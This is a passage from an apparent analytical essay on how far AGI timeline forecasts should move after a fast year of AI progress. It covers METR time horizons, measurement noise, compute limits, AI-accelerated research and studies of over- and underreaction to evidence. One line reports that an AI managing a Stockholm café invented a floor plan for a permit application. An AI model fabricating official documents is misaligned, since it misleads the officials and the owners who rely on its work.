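Averaging the paces also makes the milestone look too close. At the average pace of 2.36 doublings a year, the milestone would take 4.4 years, but the average of the two waits is 4.8 years. A forecaster who wants an expected date should therefore work out the date for each trend and then average the dates.

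In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. Doubling every seven months would raise it to about 16 hours by the end of the year, and the faster trend since 2024 would raise it to about 43. Cotra's median forecast was between the two, at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Benjamin Todd similarly made forecasts halfway between two trends. If each trend was equally likely to hold, the chance of exceeding 43 hours should have been about a quarter, because half of the faster trend's possible results would be above its central prediction. Cotra later concluded that the median, and especially the top of the range, should have been higher. Faisal reported that by November the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week. That is close to the faster trend, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

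### Errors in the measured horizon

So far the example has treated all three doublings as real progress, but some of the gain could be measurement error. According to METR, the error bars on one model's horizon have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, or a standard deviation of half a doubling. The year's gain is the difference between two such measurements, so if their errors are independent, measurement error alone gives it a standard deviation of about 0.7 doublings.

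In that case, the forecaster should also doubt the final reading of 12 hours. A Kalman filter can estimate the horizon and its pace of growth together. With these errors, it estimates a horizon of about 9 hours and a pace of 2.14 doublings a year, so the date moves 1.4 years earlier instead of 1.6. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which implies a standard deviation of more than 0.9 doublings. If the final reading were that uncertain, the date should move only about ten months earlier.

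An error that affects every model equally changes the estimated time horizons much more than their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

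In the example, a factor of 2.3 adds or removes 1.2 doublings of distance, which shifts the arrival date by seven or eight months. The fast year still moves that date by 1.5 to 1.8 years. The data are therefore a better guide to how far a forecast should move than to the date itself. This may not hold if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, because that could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data.

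The choice of tasks can affect the estimated pace more. When METR switched to its version 1.1 tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The estimated pace therefore rose from 3.4 doublings a year to 4.1, a change as large as the yearly noise in the example.

### Estimating the noise from a few years

The example assumes that the forecaster knows how much progress varies from year to year, but a real forecaster has to estimate this from very little data. The yearly gains for 2023 to 2025 have a standard deviation of 0.36 doublings on METR's version 1.1 tasks and 0.76 on the original tasks.

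The first figure implies a weight of 0.66 on the new year and moves the date 2.2 years earlier. The second implies a weight of 0.30 and moves it 1.5 years earlier. Both figures are very uncertain, because with only three observations the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

Using individual models instead of years gives more data points but not much more independent evidence. Models released in the same year share training methods and hardware, and METR tests them on the same tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* estimates the uncertainty in its dates by redrawing its set of models 10,000 times and refitting the trend. The paper notes that the resulting ranges leave out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks. They also leave out how differently a whole year could have gone, since the data contain only one version of each year.

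### Extreme years

The weight formula gives every surprise the same 34% weight, however large. If the year had brought six doublings, the estimated pace would rise to 3.16 doublings a year. But under the example's assumptions, the chance of a result that high is less than one in a million, so a forecaster who saw one should suspect that the assumptions are wrong.

Real errors and changes often have fat tails, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Korenblit found this in the times that different people take on the same METR task. How a forecaster should respond to an extreme year depends on whether the fat tail is in the errors or the changes.

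Suppose one year in ten is a fluke, with noise of 2 doublings instead of 0.7. A six-doubling year is then almost certainly a fluke, and the forecaster should largely ignore it. Now suppose instead that the noise is normal, but there is a 10% chance that the forecaster is badly wrong about the pace, with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5. Then they should believe most of what they saw:

| Assumption | Pace after 3 doublings | Pace after 6 doublings |
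|---|---|---|
| Normal distributions throughout | 2.15 | 3.16 |
| One year in ten is a fluke | 2.11 | 1.97 |
| 10% chance of being badly wrong about the pace | 2.22 | 5.53 |

If flukes are the more likely explanation, a year with six doublings should raise the estimate less than a year with three. The three assumptions lead to nearly the same estimate after an ordinary fast year, so a forecaster can't tell which is right from a record of ordinary years. The forecaster needs other evidence, such as whether the result holds up on different tasks.

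### If the pace won't stay constant

Dividing the remaining distance by one pace assumes the pace stays the same until the milestone. Sarma and colleagues list this as a basic limitation of extrapolating trends, because extrapolation can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. In the example, about six of the 10.38 doublings lie beyond 30 hours, the length of METR's longest version 1.1 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that some doublings are much easier than others even within the range METR has tested.

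We can't determine the shape of the trend from past data either. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's results, and all of them fitted equally well. The 95% interval for when the horizon reaches 125 years of work is June 2031 to October 2033 with a constant doubling time, and July 2028 to March 2032 with a curve that gets steeper.

The pace could also fall. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled the horizon's growth rate as proportional to the growth rate of computing power. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they found that a one-month horizon would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Their model assumes that AI can't speed up progress by replacing researchers' labour, so it suits a forecaster who doubts that such a speedup will matter much.

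A fast year moves the forecast further if a slowdown is expected. Suppose the pace will halve three years after the start of the year. The original forecast would then be 9.1 years, because the last 5.2 doublings would happen at the slower pace. After the fast year, only 3.1 doublings would be left for the slow period, and the forecast would be 5.9 years. The fast year therefore moves the date by 3.2 years, compared with 1.6 years at a constant pace.

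### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecaster may want to confirm a fast year by looking at other benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues say that agreement between independent trends, such as growth in computing power and in time horizons, should increase confidence. But these trends are rarely independent. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, for example, growth in computing power drives the growth in time horizons.

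Benchmarks overlap even more. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to the WeirdML problems and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. This is close to METR's estimate of 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023. The agreement is useful because the tasks are different, but many of the AI models are the same, including GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If a company releases an unusually good model in December instead of January, both benchmarks will show faster progress that year.

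For n benchmarks with equally large errors, the variance of the average error is:

**noise variance × (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) / n**

With a correlation of zero, five benchmarks cut the variance to a fifth. With a correlation of 0.8, they cut it only to 84% of what it was. The table shows the effect on the forecaster who started with a 10% chance of the faster trend, if every benchmark shows a gain of exactly 3 doublings:

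| Number of benchmarks | Chance of the faster trend if errors are independent | If errors have a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 76% | 42% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 45% |

Someone who multiplies the five likelihood ratios together will be almost certain of the trend, but given how much the benchmarks overlap, its probability is still slightly below 50%. One way to estimate the overlap is to check whether the benchmarks ran ahead of their trends in the same past years, though only a few such years exist.

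## Whether the causes of the year's gain will last

Two forecasters can agree that AI's time horizon doubled three times in a year, and agree on how much of the gain was noise, but still move their dates by different amounts. Their dates depend on how fast they think progress will be in the remaining years, which depends on what they think caused the gain and whether they expect those causes to last.

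In the earlier worked example, the milestone was a time horizon of 2,000 hours. The forecaster expected 1.71 doublings a year, the year brought three, and 7.38 were left. If all three doublings are real, the remaining wait under four explanations might look like this, with invented figures for the later paces:

| Cause of the fast year | Doublings a year afterwards | Years left | Date moves earlier by |
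|---|---|---|---|
| One unusually large model | 1.71 | 4.3 | 0.75 years |
| Faster growth in computing power, for two more years | 3, then 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 years |
| A new training method that keeps working | 3 | 2.5 | 2.6 years |
| AI speeding up AI research | 3 at first, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last | 1.8 | 3.3 years |

### More computing power

If a year was fast because companies used more computing power, the forecaster needs to know how long that growth can continue. Whitfill and colleagues built their model to answer this. It starts with the time horizon, Y, which depends on the computing power used in training, C, and the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

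**Y = F(A × C)**

Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing power, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. If computing power for experiments grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at a fixed multiple of that rate. Both A and C then grow in proportion to the growth of computing power. The last assumption is that F is a power law, so that each doubling of A × C multiplies the horizon by the same factor. This gives:

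**future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)**

If the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon, even if the total amount of computing power keeps rising.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line, flattening a little at the top. They consider this consistent with the power law but not decisive, since it comes from only two families.

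They then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply that its computing power will grow at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. This slowdown delays a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the doublings fall in the slow period. If the flattening is real, both delays are longer.

The model has two weaknesses as a guide to 2026. It relies on the horizon having doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but the horizon has doubled about every four months since 2024. Unless the growth of computing power sped up by as much, something else raised the pace, and we can't use the formula to judge whether that will last. The model also assumes that AI can't replace researchers' labour, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without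 more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of computing power still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. But unlike the number of human researchers, the supply of AI labour could rise automatically as AI improves.

Wiblin gives a reason to expect a slowdown around 2030. The number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. The AI industry has grown much faster, partly by taking chips and memory away from phones, computers and games, and by 2030 there may be little left to take. A forecaster who expects the milestone in 2035 has to account for this limit, which mostly doesn't affect a forecast of 2028.

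### Larger models, new methods and longer answers

A very large model can bring future progress forward without adding to it. Wiblin thinks Anthropic may have trained Mythos earlier than past trends implied for a model of that size, and he counts the jump as about three months ahead of schedule. That lead lasts only if later models are early too. If the next very large model can't be trained until chips that were due in 2028 anyway arrive, progress returns to the old trend and the forecast date shouldn't move.

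A new training method, such as reinforcement learning, can speed up progress for years while companies scale it up, but perhaps only for some kinds of work. According to Wiblin, METR and others have found that the amount of feedback AI gets on whether it is succeeding best predicts where it improves fastest. A forecaster who attributes the year's gain to the method should therefore expect the pace to continue in coding, where such feedback is plentiful, and make a separate estimate for other work.

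AI can also become much more useful in a year without any new method or change of pace. In late 2025, many programmers suddenly could leave whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin attributes this to ordinary scaling, which had made mistakes at each step rare enough for the AI to finish long tasks. If an AI gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, it completes the task 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. Programmers' excitement is therefore a poor guide to how much the underlying pace changed.

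Using more computing power per answer looked like the least durable cause. In January 2026 Wiblin argued that it might explain more than half of the gains in 2025, which would have made AI steadily more expensive to use. By July he had largely withdrawn the argument, after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed METR's data and found that AI's cost stayed at about 3% of a person's for the same task. Models were using more computing power per answer mainly because they were doing bigger tasks.

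This is one analysis of one benchmark, but it makes the gains of 2025 look more sustainable. It also leaves room for another jump, because a company could spend about 30 times as much on each task before AI became as expensive as a person. Progress would return to its old pace after that jump.

### If AI is speeding up AI research

The most important possible cause is AI itself, because gains from AI could produce further gains. In November, Cotra used METR's conclusion that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI, to calculate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working.

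She first separated software from hardware. AI's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, that work must more than double in speed for the overall pace to double. When a share f of the old growth came from algorithms, the required factor is:

**1 + 1/f**

This is 3 if algorithms contributed half of the growth and 2.5 if they contributed two-thirds. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

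Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, so the rate of progress on algorithms is proportional to the square root of their product. Making progress two to three times as fast with the same chips would then take four to nine times as much labour.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that, after several months of this, AI must now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about twelve.

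If better AI speeds up researchers further, the pace of progress will keep rising. Cotra concludes that naively extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year.

Such an extrapolation is sensitive to how quickly progress keeps accelerating. In the past year, Anthropic made progress that would have taken two years at its old pace. If we call that amount one block, and the next block takes six months, the one after it three, and so on, an endless series of blocks fits into a single year. If each block instead takes 76% as long as the one before, the series takes 3.2 years, and at 90% it takes nine. If the blocks don't get shorter, the series never ends. One fast year is very little evidence about which ratio is right.

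Other evidence supports Cotra. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the relevant analysis. He also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

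### Scarce chips and harder ideas

The assumption that labour and computing power matter equally affects Cotra's result a great deal. The table uses the same formula with other weights on labour:

| Weight on labour | Extra labour needed to improve algorithms 2.5 times as fast | Speed-up from ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 16x | 2.2x |
| One-half | 6x | 3.2x |
| Two-thirds | 4x | 4.6x |

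Whitfill and colleagues' main model sets the weight on labour to zero, so extra labour has no effect. But when they add researchers to the model, they use an estimated weight of about two-thirds for OpenAI. Wiblin reads Anthropic's documentation for Mythos as implying that computing power matters much more than staff. Someone who agrees with him must either believe that AI has multiplied researchers' labour by well over ten or doubt that AI caused most of the doubling.

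Gains could also stop compounding if new ideas become harder to find. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year of a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon. Loosely speaking, that is a 365-fold gain in productivity, yet the field's rate of progress stayed roughly constant over the decade.

In economists' models of this feedback loop, a number called r measures how strongly extra research labour speeds up progress relative to how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last when r is above 1, and more time when r is below 1. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, cite an estimate of r with a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09. Using a distribution chosen to match that interval, they calculate a 74% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median wait for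 runaway growth is 17 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years. They present these figures as an illustration rather than a forecast.

### What other companies report

Google's evidence from October suggests the opposite. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but finds that AI is automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

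A month later, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark is compatible with Google's earlier assessment if AI helps a great deal with particular tasks while other steps still set the overall pace. Faster releases also don't require faster progress, because a company can release smaller improvements more often. Google's assessment is better evidence about its pace than an interview remark, though it could soon be out of date.

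Google's finding doesn't contradict METR, which studied a different company, but it adds to the doubts about applying Anthropic's doubling to the whole industry.

Figures on how much companies use AI can't settle the disagreement. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that, by mid-August, its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but they point out that this doesn't measure how much useful research labour the agents add. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes the same disagreement. Some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

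Evidence about judgment is more useful, because writing code is only part of research. Anthropic tested whether Mythos could suggest better research directions than its staff had chosen, using AI models to judge which direction was better. Mythos did so 64% of the time in cases picked because the person had gone wrong, but only 20% of the time when the person thought they had chosen well. Wiblin thinks the company's evidence is consistent with self-improvement becoming important in 2027 or 2028, but doesn't prove that it will.

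### When progress comes in large steps

Even if the feedback loop is real, one year may reveal little about when it will take off. Li and colleagues studied this with a model in which ideas arrive at random and each improves AI by a fixed percentage. Better AI makes the next idea arrive sooner on average. They set r at about 1.4 and the initial rate of progress at roughly one doubling every 4.5 months, then calculated when capability would become infinite. That can't happen in reality, but it marks when growth runs away in the model.

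They also asked when an observer could tell this process from steady growth with a 5% chance of error. All times are in months:

| Improvement from each idea | Average time to runaway growth | 5% to 95% range | Average time left at detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 0.3 |

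The date is predictable when there are many small ideas, because good and bad luck cancel out. If there are only a few huge ones, the date depends almost entirely on when the first few arrive. In the last row, the range extends 18 months below the average but 32 months above it, because a long wait for the first idea delays all the others. The warning shrinks to about eight days because the acceleration isn't clear to the observer until several ideas have arrived, and by then little time is left.

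A real forecaster would do worse than the observer in the model, because the forecaster sees model releases and benchmark scores rather than each idea as it arrives. The observer in the model also knows the original rate and exactly what kind of acceleration to look for.

Under the model, if progress is lumpy, the expected date should jump earlier whenever an idea arrives and drift later while nothing happens. A quiet year should therefore move the forecast later, and a breakthrough soon afterwards can justify a large revision in the other direction.

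If an improvement takes a fixed time to reach the AI systems doing the research, capability never becomes infinite in a non-random version of the model, but it can still grow extremely fast. With a three-month delay, the number of doublings achieved so far itself doubles about every six months.

The model's dates are illustrations, because nobody has measured how large AI's "ideas" are and the model leaves out limits on computing power and data. It is more useful for showing that someone who expects a few large breakthroughs should forecast a wider range of dates than someone who expects thousands of small ones, even if they agree about the average pace.

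### Clean tasks and messy jobs

A fast year may also be weak evidence about a milestone because of what the tests measure. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Most jobs also require people to decide what needs doing, deal with odd problems, and wait months to find out whether a decision was right. Wiblin calls the gap between the two kinds of work one of the biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

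On clean tasks, progress has been faster than even some optimists expected. In July Wiblin was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics. In September, OpenAI's models solved one of the most famous problems in the field by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. AI has also improved quickly at well-defined office work, which OpenAI's GDPval test measures with tasks from 44 occupations. In September 2025 the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time, and by July 2026 graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The later graders were AI models, so the true gain may be smaller.

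Results are much weaker when AI has to do something closer to a whole job. Wiblin describes these tests, with results as of July:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business | About $10,000 at the end, up from $1,000 a year earlier; a good human player could make over $60,000 |
| AA-Briefcase, a month of office work | Claude Fable 5 completed every part of a task about 3% of the time |
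| A real café in Stockholm, managed by AI | Bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| A real shop in San Francisco, managed by AI | Bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent |

The café's AI manager hired baristas and dealt with Swedish officials, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. These are single trials, and most new cafés run by people fail too. Models are clearly improving, and Wiblin describes the change as going from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". He can't tell whether they are improving faster or more slowly on tasks like these than on clean ones, because no common scale covers both. Kinniment and colleagues likewise warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

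The effect on a forecast depends on how much progress on clean tasks spills over to messy work. Suppose a milestone requires both, and messy work is the bottleneck, needing six more doublings at an expected rate of one a year. Clean tasks then see 1.29 more doublings in a year than expected. If none of that surprise carries over to messy work, the forecast date shouldn't move. If half of it does, the date moves about eight months earlier, and if all of it does, about 15 months. Wiblin says that, four years after ChatGPT's release, outsiders still don't know how large these spillovers are.

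Even on clean tasks, a measured horizon may overstate how close AI is to replacing an employee. METR's human testers were new to the software they worked on. Wiblin thinks someone who knew it well might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. Measured against that person, AI's horizon would be 3.3 doublings shorter, or about 13 months of progress at four months per doubling. Like other errors that affect every model equally, this one changes the forecast date much more than the size of the year's update.

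Messy work matters less for an Automated Coder than for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also has to choose what to study, or for AGI, which would have to run the café. Wiblin says that if AI-managed shops became profitable and began to compete with human managers, he would take it as a big sign that AI was close to doing entire jobs.

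## How people misread noisy trends, and how to test for it

Many forecasters revise their dates by judgment rather than by formula. Psychologists and economists study this kind of judgment with problems, usually about draws of coloured balls or cards, for which Bayes' rule gives the right answer. People overreact to the evidence in some problems and underreact in others, depending largely on how informative the evidence is and how often the underlying situation changes.

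### Spotting a switch

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, gave people a problem much like an AI forecaster's. A computer drew balls from a bin of mostly red balls. Before any given draw, it might switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. After each ball, participants stated the probability that the switch had happened. Forty people at the University of Chicago each judged 18 sequences of ten balls and earned more for more accurate estimates.

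The experiment had 12 conditions, and participants always knew which one they were in. The chance of a switch before each draw was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. The bins were split 60/40, 75/25 or 90/10, so a blue ball favoured the blue bin by a likelihood ratio of 1.5, 3 or 9.

People paid attention to the colour of the balls but too little to these background facts. Massey and Wu call this system neglect. In the model that best fits the answers, participants treated a ball's likelihood ratio of 1.5 as about 2.1, and a ratio of 9 as about 5.5. They also gave too much weight to a low chance of a switch and too little to a high one.

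System neglect predicts relatively more overreaction when switches are rare and the balls uninformative, and relatively more underreaction when switches are common and the balls informative. When switches were most common and the balls most informative, a blue ball should have raised the typical estimate by 23 percentage points but raised it by only 12. When switches were rarest and the balls least informative, the increase should have been 6 points but was 2. The second shortfall is smaller in points but larger in proportion, so Massey and Wu's other two experiments are clearer evidence.

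In one experiment, 32 students judged sequences chosen so that the correct final answer was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%. This left them room to err in either direction, which they would not have had if the correct answer were near 0% or 100%. They still tended to answer too high when switches were rare and the balls uninformative, and too low when switches were frequent and the balls informative.

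In the other experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the most stable and least informative condition, they started when the true probability of a switch was only 11% on average. In the most changeable and informative one, they waited until it was 90%.

The type of question also mattered. Participants mostly underreacted when they stated probabilities, but those who had to pick a colour changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. A forecaster who publishes percentages and a commentator who must declare whether AI has "hit a wall" might therefore make opposite mistakes in response to the same evidence.

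*Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) found that people improved with practice on average, but hardly at all in some of the 12 conditions studied. Learning depended heavily on how consistent the feedback was. Someone forecasting AGI gets one new year of data at a time and may wait decades to learn whether the forecast was good.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Massey and Wu built on an idea from Griffin and Tversky's *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). People pay too much attention to the strength of evidence, which is how extreme it looks, and too little to its weight, which is how reliable it is.

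Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, and you want to know which side. Getting 32 heads in 60 flips is stronger evidence for heads than getting four in five, though it looks less convincing. Only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters, and it is four after the 60 flips and three after the five. If you started with even odds, the chance that the coin favours heads is 97% after the 60 flips and 93% after the five. The five flips resemble a single spectacular AI release, and the 60 resemble a slight but persistent rise across dozens of models.

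In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) measured how overreaction and underreaction vary with the strength of the evidence. They told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks at random, showed them a card from it, and asked how likely each deck was. The cards provided evidence at 16 levels of strength. They noted that earlier experiments of this kind had rarely used very weak evidence, which may be why psychologists came to see underreaction as the usual mistake.

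People overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. The crossover came when the right answer was 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the answers gives these typical responses:

| Right answer | Likelihood ratio | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 52% |
| 55% | 1.2 | 56% |
| 64% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 80% | 4 | 76% |
| 95% | 19 | 88% |

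People treated the weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was. The resulting error was only one point, but such errors can add up. Suppose 12 independent pieces of AI news arrive in a year, each favouring a faster pace by a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Their combined ratio is 3.1, which should raise a 50% belief in the faster pace to 76%. A forecaster who misreads evidence in the way the curve describes will end the year at 85% if they update on each item as it arrives, but at 73% if they update once on an annual report containing the same evidence. The size and direction of the error can therefore depend on how often a forecaster updates.

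People also seem to seek out weak evidence. When participants could pay to see cards, they bought too many uninformative ones and too few informative ones.

### Small steps in forecasting tournaments

Forecasters of real events don't know the right probability at any moment, but researchers can check their accuracy once the outcomes are known. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people who forecast geopolitical events in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. The tournament had 481 questions, which typically stayed open for about three months, and forecasters could revise their answers at any time.

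Atanasov and colleagues grouped forecasters by how often and how far they revised their forecasts, then measured their accuracy on different questions. The average participant revised once per question, by 20 percentage points. Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 0.5 for always saying 50% to a yes-or-no question. Forecasters who made frequent, small revisions scored 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made infrequent, large ones.

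Forecasters who made small revisions were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction. Making smaller revisions wouldn't have made people more accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the final forecasts with every revision shrunk by up to 30%, the scores got up to 4% worse. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger revisions, though the average gain was tiny. Frequent updating was not linked to more accurate first forecasts, but it was strongly linked to more accurate final ones.

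It is doubtful that the advantage of small steps carries over to a process whose underlying dynamics may change. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are far more common, as in clinical drug trials. But they think sudden political changes are unlikely to overturn the findings, because the tournament included questions on the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis.

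The study's breakdown by type of question gives more reason for caution. In 73% of the questions, an event could have happened by a deadline but didn't. Small revisions were strongly linked to accuracy on those questions. On the rest, the link was about a third as strong and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although only 165 forecasters had answered enough of them to be included. Frequent updating helped by similar amounts on both types of question. A forecaster who wants to copy the best tournament participants should therefore review the evidence often, but shouldn't limit how far one review can move the forecast.

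### Does the forecast move too much?

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test for overreaction that doesn't require knowing the right probability, which no one can determine for an event like AGI by 2035. Someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, become more certain. If their probability swings back and forth while they stay as uncertain as before, they are probably overreacting.

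The test compares how much a probability moves with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the two are equal in expectation.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If a probability changes from p to q, then movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is:

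**(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)**

Under the conservation rule, q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive when the probability moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away, so the test detects people whose probabilities return towards 50% too often.

Suppose a forecaster's chance of AGI by a fixed date goes from 20% to 35%, back to 20%, and then to 40%:

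| Revision | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 35% | 0.0225 | −0.0675 | 0.09 |
| 35% to 20% | 0.0225 | 0.0675 | −0.045 |
| 20% to 40% | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.085 | −0.08 | 0.165 |

Uncertainty rose by 0.08, from 0.16 to 0.24, so the forecaster moved a good deal and ended up less certain.

This record proves nothing on its own, because sensible forecasters sometimes get surprising news. If each revision had been equally likely to go the same distance in the other direction, the total excess would have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the forecaster's 0.165 is only about one standard deviation above zero.

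Good and bad luck should cancel out over many records. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the standard version of the test only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take 36 records like this one. If those records were independent and had the same average excess, that average would be more than six standard deviations above zero. But records from 36 people who follow the same AI news are not independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the same average would be only 1.2 standard deviations above zero. Forecasts on unrelated questions are therefore much more useful for this test than many people's forecasts of AGI.

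A single forecasting record can be suspicious if it shows extreme movement. For a sensible forecaster who starts at 50% and continues until the outcome is known, expected movement is 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that actual movement will exceed 2.69 at most 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true 5% cutoff is about 1.31. Reaching 1.31 with 20-point swings would take 33 of them. A single record can't show that someone moved too little, because a sensible forecast can reach the right answer in tiny steps when nothing dramatic happens.

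The test requires probabilities rather than median dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that expected values can swing wildly and still be rational if a rare, enormous outcome balances the swings. Readers can learn little from the size of a change unless they know how uncertain the forecaster was. Forecasters who want others to be able to check their AGI forecasts should therefore publish the probability that AGI will arrive by each of a few fixed dates, and keep the definition of AGI the same.

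Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to the beliefs of more than three thousand forecasters about nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty could justify. Atanasov and colleagues also found excess movement in their tournament data, almost all of it among people who made large revisions. This seems to conflict with their finding that most forecasters would have gained from larger revisions. Both findings could hold if people moved too little on real news but also changed their minds for no good reason. Excess movement can also come from giving too little weight to one's earlier view, so the test can reveal a problem without identifying its cause.

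Markets show both errors, so experience and high stakes evidently don't eliminate them. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler applied the same comparison to over five million sports bets and to the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each day's news was weak evidence about it, and too little near the end, when news was highly informative. Option prices switched from moving too much to moving too little about two weeks before the options expired.

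### Do revisions keep going the same way?

Another test checks whether people react too slowly. If news justifies raising a probability by ten points, but a forecaster raises it by five this quarter and five the next, the first revision predicts the second. Under Bayes' rule it shouldn't, because the first revision should already reflect all the information available at the time. The test multiplies each change by the one before it and averages the results over many records. The average should be about zero. A positive average suggests underreaction, and a negative one suggests overreaction that people later correct.

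In the example above, the products are 0.15 × −0.15 and −0.15 × 0.20, which add up to −0.0525. A forecaster who went from 20% to 25%, 31% and 38% would score +0.0072. Neither record is strong evidence, since three revisions will all go the same way a quarter of the time even if increases and decreases are equally likely.

Share prices fail this test after earnings announcements. According to Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, they tend to keep drifting in the direction of their first reaction. *A model of investor sentiment* (Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny, 1998) describes how investors underreact to single announcements but overreact to a series of good or bad ones. AI forecasters could do the same by dismissing the first fast year and then treating the third as proof that progress will keep accelerating.

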